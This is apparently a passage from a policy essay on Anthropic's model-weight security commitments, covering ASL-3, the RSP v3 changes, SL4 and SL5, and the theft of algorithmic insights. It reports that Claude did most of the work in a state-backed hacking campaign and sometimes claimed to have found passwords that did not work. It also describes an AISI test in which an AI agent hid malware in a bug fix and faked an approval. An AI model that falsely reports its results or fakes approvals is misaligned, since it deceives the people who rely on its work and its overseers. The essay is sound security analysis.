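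Habryka correctly predicted that Anthropic would change the requirements. The change doesn't prove that protection against states is impossible, because a company might also drop a requirement that is merely expensive. Habryka himself allowed that very drastic measures might work. The SL5 draft fairly describes what such measures would involve, and it also says that companies may need the government's help. The two sides therefore disagree less about how hard it is to stop state attackers than about whether companies should be trying to.

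Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic came to agree in part with Habryka. In early 2026 he took responsibility for his past emphasis on weight security. He still thought it extremely important, but his priorities had changed because he better understood how hard it was to achieve against the strongest attackers.

Habryka also believed the promise had done harm. When people told him the United States had to stay ahead of China in AI, he would answer that China could steal the weights of any really powerful model. Some replied that this couldn't be right, because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. If others reasoned the same way, an unrealistic security promise may have made a race look safer than it was.

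### Whether criminals can now attack like states

ASL-3 security depends on distinguishing ordinary criminals from attackers with the abilities of a state, including the roughly ten non-state groups that the standard excludes. AI models may be making that number out of date.

The hackers in the November 2025 report needed few people. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with humans making a handful of important decisions in each attack. RAND's strongest criminal group has ten people, while its standard state operation has 100. If AI does 90 per cent of the work, people do only a tenth of it, and a group of ten could run an operation that used to need:

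10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 people

AI would then have given a criminal group the equivalent of a state agency's staff. That comparison overstates the group's abilities, because a state also has spies, gives its hackers legal protection, and has spent years gaining access to networks. The hackers in this case already worked for a state, so the campaign doesn't show that a criminal group could have done the same. They relied mostly on publicly available tools and broke into only a few of their targets, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work.

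Thiergart said that someone had recently used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. People had considered this a fairly high bar for an AI model. A complete attack chain takes much more than a single flaw, but finding flaws is one of the skills that used to distinguish the best-resourced groups from the rest.

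In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, an AI agent combined several steps, hiding malware in a bug fix and faking an approval. But we can't tell from one attempt in a test how often such an attack would succeed against a company watching for it, or how many criminal groups could direct one.

This evidence suggests that more groups will be able to build new attack chains, though it doesn't give a new number to replace ten. The standard is unclear about what should happen as that number grows. If the criteria stay fixed, the number of excluded groups could rise to 30 or 50, and ASL-3 would protect against a shrinking share of attackers without any change in the text. If the number is instead kept at about ten, Anthropic would have to stop groups that it once would have excluded.

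The requirement for state-level resources or backing favours the stricter reading. A gang doesn't gain a government's money or protection by using an AI model, so it remains in scope even if it learns to build new attack chains. Under that reading, Anthropic would need steadily better defences to keep meeting the same standard. Anthropic says in its roadmap that it can't assure "a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

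AI may also blur the standard's distinction between targeted and untargeted state attacks. The distinction made sense when a state had to choose between sending one crude email to thousands of companies and assigning skilled people to a single victim. If AI agents can study 30 victims and adapt the attack to each, a single campaign can be both broad and targeted.

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own systems. In February 2026, Anthropic considered a project to assess how well AI could find vulnerabilities, repair them automatically and spot unusual activity. It isn't clear whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Defenders have the advantage of seeing their own code, but they have to install each repair on every machine, because an attacker can get in through a single one they missed.

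### What happened to the stronger security requirements

According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in the RSP's first version to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic never fully defined ASL-4, but it tied protection against states to its higher thresholds. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

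The table compares version 2.2, which applied to Opus 4, with version 3.4 from July 2026. The thresholds in the two versions are similar but not identical.

| What the model can do | Security in version 2.2 | Version 3.4: recommended for the industry | Version 3.4: Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Maintain or improve ASL-3 |
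| Help a well-resourced team develop new ones | ASL-4 expected | Roughly SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams | Protection against states | Roughly SL4 | Security research projects and close monitoring of internal work |

For the two higher thresholds, Anthropic recommends stronger security than it promises to provide. It aspires to meet the recommendations but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

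Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. The US government had shown little interest in regulating AI safety, and a single company might be unable to provide the stronger protections. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining ASL-4 as an easy standard to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It therefore changed the policy openly, before it had a model that needed ASL-4.

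There is a good argument for companies acting together, because a state that wants a frontier model can steal it from whichever company protects it worst. If three companies have equally good models and only one reaches SL4, that company bears the full cost of the extra security, but the state can still get an equally good model from either of the others. The argument fails if one company's model is clearly better than the rest, because thieves then have no substitute.

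Anthropic has committed to delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate large research teams and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to match its competitors' safety if all those with such models can make strong arguments of their own. Neither commitment applies in a close race where at least one competitor is careless.

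In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thought this was the most likely situation and expected Anthropic to carry on. He described the new policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments, and noted that Anthropic would mostly decide for itself whether its arguments were strong. He also worried that the company would no longer maintain the practical ability to pause. He criticised the policy but didn't examine the quality of Anthropic's defences.

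Another problem with the commitment for a company in the lead is that strong security takes a long time to build. If Anthropic discovered that it had a large lead and decided it needed SL4, it couldn't get vetted staff or suitable buildings in a few weeks. Unless it had prepared in advance, it would have to delay for much longer, perhaps until the lead had disappeared. The commitment would then lapse, because it lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

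It is also doubtful whether SL4 is strong enough for the highest threshold. Anthropic wants developers to show that even users and thieves backed by "top-tier states" would not become much more dangerous, and expects this to require security roughly in line with SL4. But RAND defined SL4 as protection against a state's standard operations, and only SL5 is meant to address its top priorities. A model that could do the work of a whole research department would probably be one of those priorities, and Thiergart and colleagues chose this kind of model as a main use for SL5.

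The objection predates version 3. *The Checklist*, an essay on what succeeding at AI safety will involve, proposed that early transformative AI would need protection against all but the most sophisticated state attacks. A commenter replied that this was roughly SL4 and seemed insufficient, since the essay also predicted that the weights would be among the world's most sought-after resources.

Anthropic could answer that SL4 is only its current estimate. It says the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers who aren't bound by a credible safety regime, so a company might need more than SL4 if the most capable states didn't join such a regime. When it set up its "moonshot" security projects, Anthropic also acknowledged that the world's best-resourced attackers may one day target it. Those projects are meant to explore unprecedented levels of security, but completing a research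 project is a much weaker requirement than stopping a state's attacks.

The new policy requires more openness about the gap. Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months and say whether its models have crossed the industry thresholds and, where relevant, whether it believes its protections meet the corresponding recommendations. Readers may therefore learn that a model needs SL4 and doesn't have it, although the policy wouldn't necessarily require Anthropic to stop using the model.

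### What a thief can take besides the weights

A state could still steal the knowledge of how to make the weights, even if the weights themselves were perfectly protected. RAND calls this knowledge "algorithmic insights", which include training techniques, model designs and other know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper. A state is more likely than most thieves to have the computers and engineers to use it.

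Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a sense of how much such knowledge is worth. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. Two years contain three such halvings:

2 × 2 × 2 = 8

If that trend continued, a country whose methods were two years behind could steal the newer ones and train an equally good model with about an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need. Restrictions on its supply of AI chips would then hold it back much less.

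The main technical controls on Opus 4's weights do little to protect this knowledge. Even at one megabit per second, a ten-kilobyte file describing a training method can be sent out in less than a tenth of a second. A researcher can also remember the method and pass it on without copying anything. Requiring a second person to approve access doesn't help either, because researchers already know how their own experiments worked.

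Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain algorithmic insights, and many don't involve hacking. An employee might say too much in a conference talk, describe a project to a friend, or leave a screen visible. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence and weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible routes for every grade of attacker, including amateurs. By contrast, RAND's experts had given bribery by amateurs the lowest possible score as a way to steal weights.

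Thiergart cited a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. She thought research secrets were even harder to protect than weights, and that a thief could also use them to plan better-informed sabotage.

Protecting the weights helps a little to protect the methods behind them, because someone who has the weights can work out some of those methods. RAND therefore treats good security for weights as the starting point and adds five insight security levels on top. A company can choose the two levels separately, for example SL4 for its weights and the second insight level for its methods if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights.

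The main defence for insights is compartmentalisation, meaning each employee learns only what their job requires. The first two insight levels are mostly ordinary good practice, and the third adds formal classification of information and a programme against insider threats. Protection against states would be much more intrusive and could involve isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and whom researchers may talk to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some of these measures to require years of preparation and possibly government support.

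A rival can also train an imitation of a model on the model's answers, a method called distillation. No limit on outbound data can prevent this entirely, because the answers have to reach paying customers. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped protection against distillation from its ASL-2 security standard, saying that models at that level weren't yet dangerous enough to require it. It said distillation remained a concern for more capable models.

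The ASL-3 Security Standard is about theft of the weights, but Anthropic has also taken some steps to protect its methods. Its October 2024 plan for restricting employees' access also covered information about training techniques. In February 2026 it considered a project to identify its most valuable algorithmic secrets and find a way to give them extra protection, but it chose two other "moonshot" projects instead.

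Compartmentalisation also makes it harder for employees to check on their own company. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to share its full risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Version 3.4 of the policy requires only that it share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information was sensitive enough to need tighter control as the company grew. The change is sensible protection against spies, but it means fewer employees can compare the full report with what they see at work and object if the two don't match.
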